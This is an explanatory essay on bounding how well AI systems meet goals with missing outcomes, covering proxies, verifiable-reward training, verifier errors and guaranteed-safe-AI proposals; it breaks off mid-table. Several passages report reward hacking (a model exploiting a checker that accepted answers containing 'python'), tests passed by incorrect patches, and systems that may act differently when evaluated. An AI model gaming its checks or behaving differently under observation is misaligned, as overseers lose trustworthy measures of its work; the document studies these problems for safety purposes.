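# Choosing AI goals that can be checked, and what happens to the goals that cannot

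## What does it mean to bound how well an AI meets a goal?

Partial identification is a branch of econometrics and statistics that studies quantities the data can narrow to a range but not determine exactly. A hospital that loses touch with a third of its patients cannot calculate its true recovery rate, but it can calculate the lowest and highest rates its records allow, and that range may be enough to act on. Isolated examples of such bounds go back about a century, and the economist Charles Manski developed them into a systematic method from 1989 onwards.

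AI raises the same problem, because people usually want a system to achieve something that shows up late or that they can observe for only some users. Bounding how well the system meets such a goal means reporting the lowest and highest success rates that could be true given the available records.

### Intended goals and proxies

The *intended goal* of a system is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, whether or not they can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in its place. For a system that gives medical advice, the intended goal might be the patients' health, and the proxy might be their ratings of the advice. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) starts from the problem that a system can get better at the goals people give it without getting better at what they want.

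*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, though, that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. This makes it easy to reconstruct the intention afterwards to suit whatever happened. The remedy is to fix the target in advance, for example as "well after a year". Calculating bounds on how well an AI meets that target cannot show whether it was the right target to want.

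A recent trial suggests that a proxy can track the thing it replaces only loosely. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Participants' ratings showed no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction "is not a proxy for clinical quality". That is a little strong, since their test looked for correlations above 0.30 and could have missed a weaker one. The trial also collected far more immediate opinions than information about what happened next. Of the 866 conversations analysed, participants rated 460 straight away and clinicians reviewed 272, but two weeks later the researchers obtained follow-up answers for only 95, of which 59 came from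 people who had seen a clinician in the meantime.

### Error that more data cure, and error that they do not

Suppose a clinic follows up 100 patients and reaches every one. The share who are well will still differ somewhat, by chance, from the share among all the patients it might treat. This difference is called sampling error, and it shrinks as the number of patients grows. Now suppose that 40 in every 100 patients never answer the follow-up call. A clinic with a million patients would know as little about the 400,000 who don't answer as a clinic with 100 patients knows about its 40.

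Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalizing the difference in 1949. Koopmans imagined an investigator who has unlimited data of the available kind and so knows their distribution perfectly. A quantity is *identified* if this investigator could work it out exactly using the stated assumptions, and *partially identified* if the investigator could only narrow it to a range. In the second case the investigator faces an identification problem. Better data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes, help with this problem, but more data of the same kind do not.

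Surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States show how badly sheer volume can mislead. Official counts of doses existed, so researchers could check the surveys against them. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021. An online panel with about 1,000 responses per wave, which recruited its members much more carefully, was off by 4.2 points. They split the error of a survey average into three factors:

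error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of responses, σ the spread of the outcome in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's outcome and whether the survey records it. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. When people select themselves, ρ can settle at a small nonzero value, which the middle factor magnifies greatly when N is in the hundreds of millions. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, yet its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart. They could calculate ρ only because they had the official counts. A company with millions of user ratings of its AI rarely has anything comparable to check them against.

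Tests of an AI's behaviour can have the same problem, because two systems may act identically in every situation the evaluators set up and differently elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a failure of identification in which the way a system responds to being tested helps determine what the evaluators see. More tests of the same kind do not by themselves tell the two systems apart.

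### From missing outcomes to a range

The basic calculation takes a few lines. Let q be the share of patients whose outcomes the clinic learns, w the share of those patients who are well after a year, and m the share who are well among the missing patients, whose outcomes it never learns. The law of total probability splits the overall success rate into the patients with known outcomes and the rest:

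success rate = w × q + m × (1 − q)

With enough patients, the clinic's records supply both q and w. About m, the success rate among the missing patients, the records contain nothing. But it is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. Set it to 0, as if every missing patient were ill, and the formula gives the lowest possible success rate. Set it to 1, as if every missing patient were well, and it gives the highest:

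w × q ≤ success rate ≤ w × q + (1 − q)

The width of the range is 1 − q, the share of patients with missing outcomes. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives this as a special case of a result about averages. For an outcome on a scale from g₀ to g₁, filling in g₀ for every missing case gives the lowest possible average and filling in g₁ gives the highest, so the width is (g₁ − g₀) times the missing share. The method needs a scale with both ends, because if an outcome has no upper limit, even a small missing share leaves the average without an upper bound.

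These bounds are *sharp*, meaning they are the narrowest range that the data and the stated assumptions support (here there are no assumptions about the missing patients). Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, proves this by showing that the data are compatible with both extremes. Every value in between is also compatible with the clinic's records, because some proportion of well patients among the missing would produce it, so no analysis of those records could rule it out. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes the same property by saying that any other valid range must contain this one. Anyone who reports a narrower range has therefore added an assumption or found more data. The midpoint has no special standing, since the records don't support any value in the range more than another.

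Some researchers have doubted that such ranges are useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Researchers who wanted an exact answer kept making whatever assumptions would produce one. Molinari objects to the view behind this habit, that a quantity is either identified or impossible to study. A range can rule out many values, and when it is wide, its width measures how much of any exact answer comes from assumption, which seems worth knowing before relying on that answer.

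### Two versions of an AI adviser

An imaginary clinic tests two versions, A and B, of an AI that advises patients. It randomly assigns enough patients to each version to make sampling error negligible. The intended goal is for patients to be well after a year.

For version A, the clinic learns the outcomes of 90% of patients, and 60% of those patients are well. The success rate is at least 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, if none of the other 10% are well, and at most 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64, if all of them are. For version B, the clinic learns the outcomes of only 40% of patients, and 90% of those are well, so the success rate is between 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96.

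The clinic also asks every patient to rate the advice on the spot. Everyone answers: 85% approve of A and 70% approve of B.

| | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome known | 90% | 40% | |
| Well, among those known | 60% | 90% | |
| True share well after a year | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.96 | −0.28 to +0.42 |
| Share approving of the advice | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

The difference between B and A is smallest when we subtract A's highest value from B's lowest, 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and largest when we subtract A's lowest from B's highest, 0.96 − 0.54 = +0.42. Per hundred patients, B might leave anywhere from 28 fewer to 42 more people well than A.

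Subtracting one sharp range from another does not always give a sharp range. Manski gives the example of the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of a distribution. Subtracting their ranges gives a maximum distance that would require the missing people to be at the top of the scale for the upper quartile and at the bottom for the lower one, and they cannot be in both places. *The Missing Corner* (2026) addresses the same kind of problem for estimates of cause and effect. For versions A and B, subtraction does give a sharp range, because different patients used each version and no assumption links the missing patients of one to those of the other. All of B's missing patients could be ill while all of A's are well.

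The table doesn't show which version better meets the intended goal, although two simpler comparisons give definite answers. Among patients with known outcomes, B leads 90% to 60%, but treating that as the answer assumes that the missing patients resemble the others. On approval, the proxy, A leads by 15 points, and the clinic has no missing data.

### Missing outcomes in practice

Version B's 40% is close to the follow-up rate in one large study. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, gave an AI assistant to some clinicians and not to others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that follow-up calls eight days later reached patients from 38.5% of the visits with AI and 38.6% of those without. Among the patients reached, 3.8% and 4.3%, respectively, were not feeling better. The formula above turns these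 figures into a range of roughly 1.5% to 63% for each group, so the difference between the groups could be about 60 percentage points in either direction. Ruling out the implausible case that every patient who missed a call was still ill requires an assumption about those patients. The study treats the comparison as exploratory because about 60% of the outcomes are missing.

A follow-up trial of the same tool, reported in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, lost track of only 90 of about 9,700 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without. If only those 90 are counted as missing, the worst-case range for the difference runs from about half a percentage point in the AI's favour to about 1.4 points against it. The earlier study measured a different outcome, but this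 result is clearly much more precise because the researchers followed up with patients.

The trial also used a proxy, expert reviewers' ratings of the clinicians' notes. Reviewers were more likely to judge the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI (odds ratio 1.71), but patients' results did not differ significantly. Agweyu and colleagues do not exclude a modest benefit, because treatment failure was rare and the adjusted estimate favored the AI. A larger trial would reduce the sampling error, but it would reduce the uncertainty from losing track of some patients only if it lost a smaller share of them.

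Sometimes the decision being studied creates the gap in the data. A court learns whether a defendant offends while on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a lender sees repayment only on loans it makes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on the observed cases may overstate how well an algorithm performs where it matters most. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a regulator relying on such figures could wrongly approve a system.

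### If only narrow ranges were allowed

A developer who sees a range like B's may well prefer the simple rule of giving an AI only goals whose results people can measure exactly, or at least bound tightly. When the success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, the developer can't tell whether the system is meeting the goal well.

In the clinic, a rule that allows no range wider than 0.20 would exclude "well after a year" and allow approval ratings. The clinic would then choose A, which might be the right choice but might also mean as many as 42 fewer healthy patients in every hundred. What happens if people may give an AI only goals with narrow ranges, and does this restriction move systems away from what people intended?

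The rule is one of four responses to a wide range. People can add assumptions, which narrow the range but make the conclusions less credible, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. They can collect better data, as the second Kenyan trial did. They can change the goal to something they can measure. Or they can keep the goal, accept the range and decide under uncertainty, for example by maximin (choose the option whose worst possible result is best) or by minimax regret (choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest). Changing the goal gives the clinic an exact figure at once, but no new information about its patients' health.

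## How do assumptions narrow the bounds, and at what cost?

Version B's success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96% because the clinic knows nothing about the 60% of B's patients it failed to reach. Its doctors may still think that people who miss a follow-up call are sicker than average, or that they are much like everyone else. Assuming either one rules out part of the range without any more phone calls, but the narrower range is only as believable as the assumption.

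### The law of decreasing credibility

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) summarizes the logic of empirical research as "assumptions + data → conclusions." With the same data, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions. Manski's law of decreasing credibility states that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

Part of this follows from logic, because if one assumption implies another, the first can't be more likely to be true than the second. For example, the missing patients can't be more likely to match the others exactly than to match them to within 20 percentage points. But the law does not rank two assumptions when neither implies the other, and it does not measure how much credibility a conclusion loses when an assumption is added. Manski concedes that credibility may be impossible to define, and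 points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

Data often can't settle the matter either. Whatever the clinic's records contain, they are consistent with many contradictory assumptions about the people it never reached. An analyst can keep one of these assumptions forever and challenge critics to disprove it, and a rival can do the same with the opposite assumption. Manski calls exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions *incredible certitude*.

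In his 2026 paper for philosophers, Manski connects this to the old problem that several theories can fit the same evidence. He argues that a decision maker doesn't need to pick one of them, and he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories, which people often pick, are more likely to be true. The decision maker only needs to list the possibilities that the data and credible assumptions leave open, then choose an action that is reasonable given the whole list. For the clinic, the list is the possible success rates among the missing patients.

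### Assumptions about the missing patients

A *monotonicity* assumption specifies the direction of a difference but not its size. Suppose the missing patients are no healthier than the ones the clinic reached, perhaps because sick people are less likely to answer the phone. Then at most 60% of A's missing patients and 90% of B's are well. The ranges shrink to 0.54–0.60 for A and 0.36–0.90 for B, which still overlap.

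Suppose instead that people who feel fine don't bother to answer. Then A lies between 0.60 and 0.64 and B between 0.90 and 0.96, so B is better by at least 26 points. Both assumptions are plausible and have the same form, but only the second is enough to choose between A and B.

A *bounded-variation* assumption limits how far the success rate among missing patients can differ from the rate among the others. If the limit is 20 percentage points, then 40% to 80% of A's missing patients are well, and A's overall rate is between 58% and 62%. For B, 70% to 100% of the missing patients are well (the rate can't exceed 100%), and the overall rate is between 78% and 96%. B's lowest possible rate is now 16 points above A's highest.

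Researchers most often assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, which here means that patients with missing outcomes have the same success rate as the others. The ranges then narrow to single values, 0.60 and 0.90.

| Assumption about missing patients | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.96 | −0.28 to +0.42 |
| No healthier than those reached | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.90 | −0.24 to +0.36 |
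| At least as healthy as those reached | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.90 to 0.96 | +0.26 to +0.36 |
| Within 0.2 of those reached | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.78 to 0.96 | +0.16 to +0.38 |
| Missing at random | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |

The missing-at-random assumption implies every other assumption in the table, so it cannot be more credible than any of them. The limit of 0.2 and the two claims about direction cannot be ranked this way, because none of them implies another.

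The possible error in an election poll depends heavily on what is assumed about the people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, studied a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 that reached about 1.4% of the voters it tried to call. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. They measured the poll's possible error by the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which combines sampling error with bias from nonresponse. If nonresponse is random, this is about 1.3 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, it is 49.3 points. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump reduces it to 19.7. Assuming that their support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower than the respondents' reduces it to 5.1,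 but because this assumption allows for bias in only one direction, it also moves the best estimate of his support from 54.4% to 49.5%, which puts him behind.

The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the missing-at-random assumption becomes more believable as researchers record more background information, since people who match on age, income and health are less likely to differ in some other way that affects whether they respond. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, answer that this may hold in some settings but has no general foundation, because outcomes can be missing at random among people of the same age and stop being so once researchers also match them on something else. Dominitz and Manski worry that large datasets will encourage AI researchers to think the problem has gone away. Rubin's argument seems reasonable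 as a reason to record more about patients, but the clinic can't use it to work out how much difference remains between patients who match on everything it recorded.

### How far an assumption can bend

The clinic may find it hard to defend a limit of 0.2 over one of 0.3. Instead of choosing, it can ask how large the difference would have to be before B might no longer be better. B's lowest possible rate is 0.90 − 0.6δ, where δ is the limit. A's highest possible rate rises with δ until every missing patient is well, and then stays at 0.64. The two rates meet when 0.90 − 0.6δ = 0.64, which gives a *breakdown point* of δ ≈ 0.43 for the conclusion that B is better.

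At that point all of A's missing patients are well, so the clinic doesn't have to assume anything about them. B is better as long as more than about 47% of its missing patients are well, compared with 90% of the B patients the clinic reached. If the doctors are also confident that A's missing patients are no healthier than the rest of A's patients, it is enough for 40% of B's missing patients to be well.

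The term "breakdown point" comes from robust statistics, where it usually means the share of bad data that an estimate can tolerate before it becomes useless. Horowitz and Manski connect that idea to bounds in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*. A breakdown point doesn't show whether the assumption holds, but it gives doctors a question they might be able to answer, where asking them for an exact limit would be awkward. They could also check by visiting a random sample of B's missing patients.

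### Judging a policy from past decisions

The clinic's experiment assigns people to versions at random, but most records of past decisions come from doctors, officials or companies who had reasons for their choices. Researchers who want to know how a new decision rule, or *policy*, would perform often have only these records. Each patient has a *potential outcome* under every available action, but the records contain only the outcome of the action taken.

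The usual remedy is to compare patients with the same recorded details and assume that their treatments were chosen as good as randomly. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, applied to the potential outcomes that nobody saw. It fails if a doctor noticed something that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome but didn't record it. Statisticians call such a factor an unobserved confounder.

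Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give an example of harm from relying on observational data. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less heart disease. The researchers stopped the trial early because heart disease was so much more common among women on the therapy.

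To allow for such errors, Kallus and Zhou use the *marginal sensitivity model*, which limits how strongly hidden factors could have influenced past choices:

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Here e(x) is the chance that a patient with recorded details x received a treatment, which researchers can estimate from the log. They cannot estimate e(x, y), the chance given both x and y, where y is the outcome the patient would have under that treatment. The formula limits the difference between the odds for these two chances to a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, hidden factors made no difference, and if Γ is infinite, there is no restriction. If Γ = 2 and the chance estimated from the log is 50%, the true chance could be anything from 33% to 67%.

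Suppose instead that doctors in the clinic example had chosen the version for each patient, that half of the patients with a given set of recorded details used each one, and that the clinic learned every outcome: 60% of A's users and 90% of B's were well. With Γ = 2, if A's users had used B instead, their failure rate would have been between half and twice the 10% seen among B's users. Between 80% and 95% of them would then have been well, so averaging the two halves gives 85% to 92.5% for the whole group if everyone had used B. The same reasoning gives 45% to 70% for A. B is therefore better, and it stays better until Γ reaches 4, when B's lowest rate and A's highest are both 75%. For Γ to be that large, a hidden factor would have to be able to shift a patient's chance of getting B from 50% to 80% or 20%.

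Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the best worst-case result relative to current practice. Sampling error aside, this policy never does worse than current practice if Γ is large enough to cover the actual confounding. Their work also suggests that Dominitz and Manski are too sweeping when they report finding no machine learning research that uses weak assumptions to obtain a range. Kallus and Zhou derive ranges for cases with unseen potential outcomes, which Dominitz and Manski themselves count as missing data.

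With this guarantee, the hard part is choosing Γ. Kallus and Zhou describe one approach, which is to measure how much a recorded variable such as age changes the chance of treatment and ask whether a hidden variable could plausibly matter as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) adds a check against outside evidence. Eligibility for a US job training program was random, which gave a separate set of bounds. Researchers can find how far they must relax the assumption of no hidden confounding before the sensitivity model's range becomes wider than those bounds.

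*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an evaluation when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. This advice is sound only if Γ is credible, since anyone can produce a narrow range by choosing a small Γ. A simulation in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) varied a similar parameter while keeping the kind and amount of data the same. The range for one treatment's average outcome grew from almost a single value, 3.92, to 3.35–4.50 when the parameter was 2, and to 2.75–5.09 when it was 5.

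Long sequences of decisions are much harder. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical treatment that does nothing, given by doctors who can sense which patients will recover. With Γ = 2, the doctors give it at each step to 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of the rest. After ten steps, recoveries are 32 times as common as failures among patients treated every time. The modest bias in each decision compounds until a useless treatment looks very effective, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

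Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors influence only one decision. In their simulation of care for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, a policy of starting antibiotics immediately ranked above one that withheld them at first until Γ reached 5.6. With a cruder way of calculating the bounds, that ranking held only until 1.75, so the method can also make the bounds wide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when hidden factors may influence every decision, the bounds stop being informative near Γ = 1.5. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from assuming that only one decision is affected. That assumption is plausible for sepsis if trained staff follow standard protocols after the first choice, but much less plausible where people keep making judgments that nobody records.

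### Are such wide bounds any use?

Cochran's complaint that such bounds are too wide to use still has merit. With no assumptions, the 2024 poll shows only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. The economist Jerry Hausman made a more practical version of the complaint at a conference in 1988, when he told Manski, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

Manski replies that when credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they cannot conclude as much as they would like. He also doubts that clients are so helpless, since most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them. His main example of reporting a single figure instead is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in March 2010 that a health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, without giving a range. A day later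 its director wrote that a detailed projection beyond ten years would be meaningless because the uncertainties were too great. Uncertainties that large are unlikely to have been negligible in year ten.

The range without assumptions is often useless for making a decision, as Cochran said, but it is a starting point. Dominitz and Manski themselves say that ignoring credible information is a mistake, which they call nihilism. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, likewise stress that assumptions remain central to work with bounds, and that researchers can vary them to see what each one contributes. The clinic's range for B shrinks from 60 points to 18 once its doctors accept a limit of 0.2. If they can't defend any limit, the 60-point range is a reason to look for the missing patients. Manski (2026), in *Acceptance speech*, given for a BBVA Foundation award,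 says one harm of incredible certitude is that people who think they already know the answer see no value in research that would improve their knowledge.

### The assumption inside a proxy

If the clinic makes approval the goal, it needs no assumptions about the patients it failed to reach, because every patient rated the advice. Version A leads on approval by 85% to 70%. But the clinic wanted to know which version leaves more people well, and approval is a valid proxy for that only if the version with higher approval also does at least as well on health.

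Choosing A because its ratings imply better health also requires an assumption about the missing patients. A's success rate is at most 0.64, so for A to match or beat B, no more than about 47% of B's missing patients can be well. Among the B patients whom the clinic reached, 90% are well, so the clinic must assume a gap of at least 43 points between the two groups. That contradicts missing at random, the limit of 0.2, and the belief that the missing patients are at least as healthy. The records can't refute the assumption, but a doctor would probably want evidence before agreeing that more than half of B's missing patients are ill, and a doctor who relies on the ratings has accepted that claim without any.

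The clinic may not need to assume that approval ranks the options correctly. It may decide that it cares about approval for its own sake, which changes its goal openly. It may also choose A for another reason, such as A's guarantee that 54% of patients will be well, compared with only 36% for B. And sometimes people have good evidence that a proxy ranks options correctly, which makes the assumption as reasonable as any other.

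However, that evidence has to come from earlier comparisons between versions in which someone measured both approval and health. A link between approval and health among individual patients is not enough. Suppose satisfied patients are healthier than dissatisfied ones under both versions: 62% are well against 52% with A, and 85% against 75% with B. Approval then predicts health from patient to patient in either group. Yet overall, 60.5% of A's patients and 82% of B's are well, so the version with lower approval is much better. All of these figures are compatible with the clinic's records. Even expert ratings can be a poor guide here, as they were in the second Kenyan trial.

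So the criticism is fair when people treat a proxy as evidence about the original goal without such comparisons. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, makes a similar complaint about economists who replace a question that matters with one they can answer exactly. Readers can at least see the uncertainty in the width of a bound, whereas they can't tell from "85% against 70%" that an assumption is involved. The assumption is also harder to satisfy when there are more options. With A and B, the ranking has to be right for only one pair, but a developer who uses approval to select among thousands of possible versions needs it to be right for whichever version comes out on top.

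## Why choose an AI's goal because it can be checked?

Approval ratings are a risky substitute for health because patients can like advice that doesn't help them. In some tasks, though, passing the check is almost the same as meeting the goal. Someone who wants a program that sorts lists can run it on thousands of lists and look at the results, and someone who wants a mathematical proof can have a computer check every step. Developers have good reason to prefer such tasks, because they can train a system on them cheaply and can sometimes guarantee something about what the system will do.

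### From a verdict to a training signal

The main alternative is to train on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which predicts a score for any answer. The chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

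P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another, for example, has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the language model to write answers that score highly. But the scores are only estimates of what people like, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To discourage this, developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

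Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure such as a test suite or proof checker that accepts or rejects each output. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes preference training as teaching taste, with a learned judge scoring the outputs, and this method as teaching judgment, with a program scoring them.

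Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, explain the most popular version. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

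Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training makes the choices that led to accepted answers more likely and those that led to rejected answers less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. If the verifier accepts all eight answers or none of them, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

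Once someone has written the answer key or the tests, a computer can score millions of answers without asking anyone for an opinion. When the program only compares the final number with a key, a confident tone or agreement with the user doesn't affect the score. Mathematics and programming suit the method because they already have answer keys, test suites and proof checkers. By contrast, Kyars's textbook on the method, *What is RLVR?*, calls writing extremely unverifiable.

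### Does ease of checking predict progress?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a bold prediction from this. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
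- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions and not only pass or fail them.

Wei expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. In a November 2025 blog post, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, argued that verifiability has become the best predictor of what AI can learn to do, because it determines how much a system can practise.

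The reasoning behind the law is persuasive, since a model that gets an accurate score within seconds can make far more corrections than one that waits a year. Wei's evidence from benchmarks is weaker. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most are easy to verify, but he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Progress on unverifiable tasks would be harder to detect, so some of the jaggedness could come from what people can measure.

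In the clinic, "well after a year" fails the second condition badly. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. Approval ratings are fast and plentiful, but the clinic doesn't know whether they meet the fourth condition. Wei's law predicts that an AI could become very good at earning approval, but this is useful only if approval tracks health.

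### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false accept*) or reject a right one (a *false reject*). Programs that compare answers with a key mostly make false rejects, such as rejecting 0.5 when the key has 1/2. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Software tests also tend to accept wrong programs, because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. An automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

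If these errors occur at random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and b the share of right answers it rejects. Right answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Training depends on this difference because it compares answers with each other. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model, so if errors were random at those rates, learning would be roughly half as fast with the language model as the verifier. At J = 0 the model being trained learns nothing useful, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

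Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which J alone does not predict.

False accepts do much more damage when the model can learn to cause them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The model had learned *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. When the word caused a false accept only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Reward hacking can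 happen even if false accepts are rare at the start of training, because the model may come to write very different answers. The checker's error rate before training therefore does not limit its error rate afterwards.

False rejects are usually less harmful than false accepts. In one study of code generation, false accepts did more harm than false rejects for the same J. But false rejects still waste correct answers and can teach a model odd habits. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker was rejecting answers in English. These results come from a narrow range of models, though, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

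Proof checkers offer the strongest protection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple argues that a small, trusted proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That seems right, but the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the problem into that statement, and an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found benchmark statements that were trivially true and so did not express the intended problem.

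### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

A high score in training or testing doesn't guarantee what a system will do in a new situation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that months of detailed evaluation preceded ChatGPT's release, and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They want developers of powerful AI to provide the kind of assurance that people expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their framework has three parts:

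- A *world model* describes what could happen if the AI takes an action.
- A *safety specification* defines which results are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it won't.

For the clinic, the specification might be that the AI never recommends a drug that interacts dangerously with another drug the patient takes. The world model would include a list of dangerous interactions and the assumption that patients' records are complete, and the verifier would check every recommendation before a patient sees it. If a patient takes a herbal remedy that nobody recorded, a recommended drug can still interact with it and harm the patient, even though the proof is correct.

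The world model does not have to predict everything exactly. It can include several ways a person might behave, as long as the verifier confirms that the AI is safe in every case. The clinic's range for its missing patients comes from the same worst-case reasoning. The guarantee holds if the person's actual behavior is one of those included, but if the model includes very many, the verifier may be unable to approve anything useful.

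Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the model weaken a guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They suggest that developers could deploy a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

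### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Often nobody knows which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right. If an action looks safe even to the member who expects the most harm from it, it is also safe according to the correct theory.

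In practice some theories are more plausible than others. The proposal starts with a probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well gain probability. A *guardrail*, a program that can block an AI's actions, then looks for the highest risk of harm among the theories that remain plausible. Suppose the clinic's AI wants to recommend a drug, and three theories remain:

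| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm from the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1% |
| Second | 0.09 | 5% |
| Third | 0.01 | 60% |

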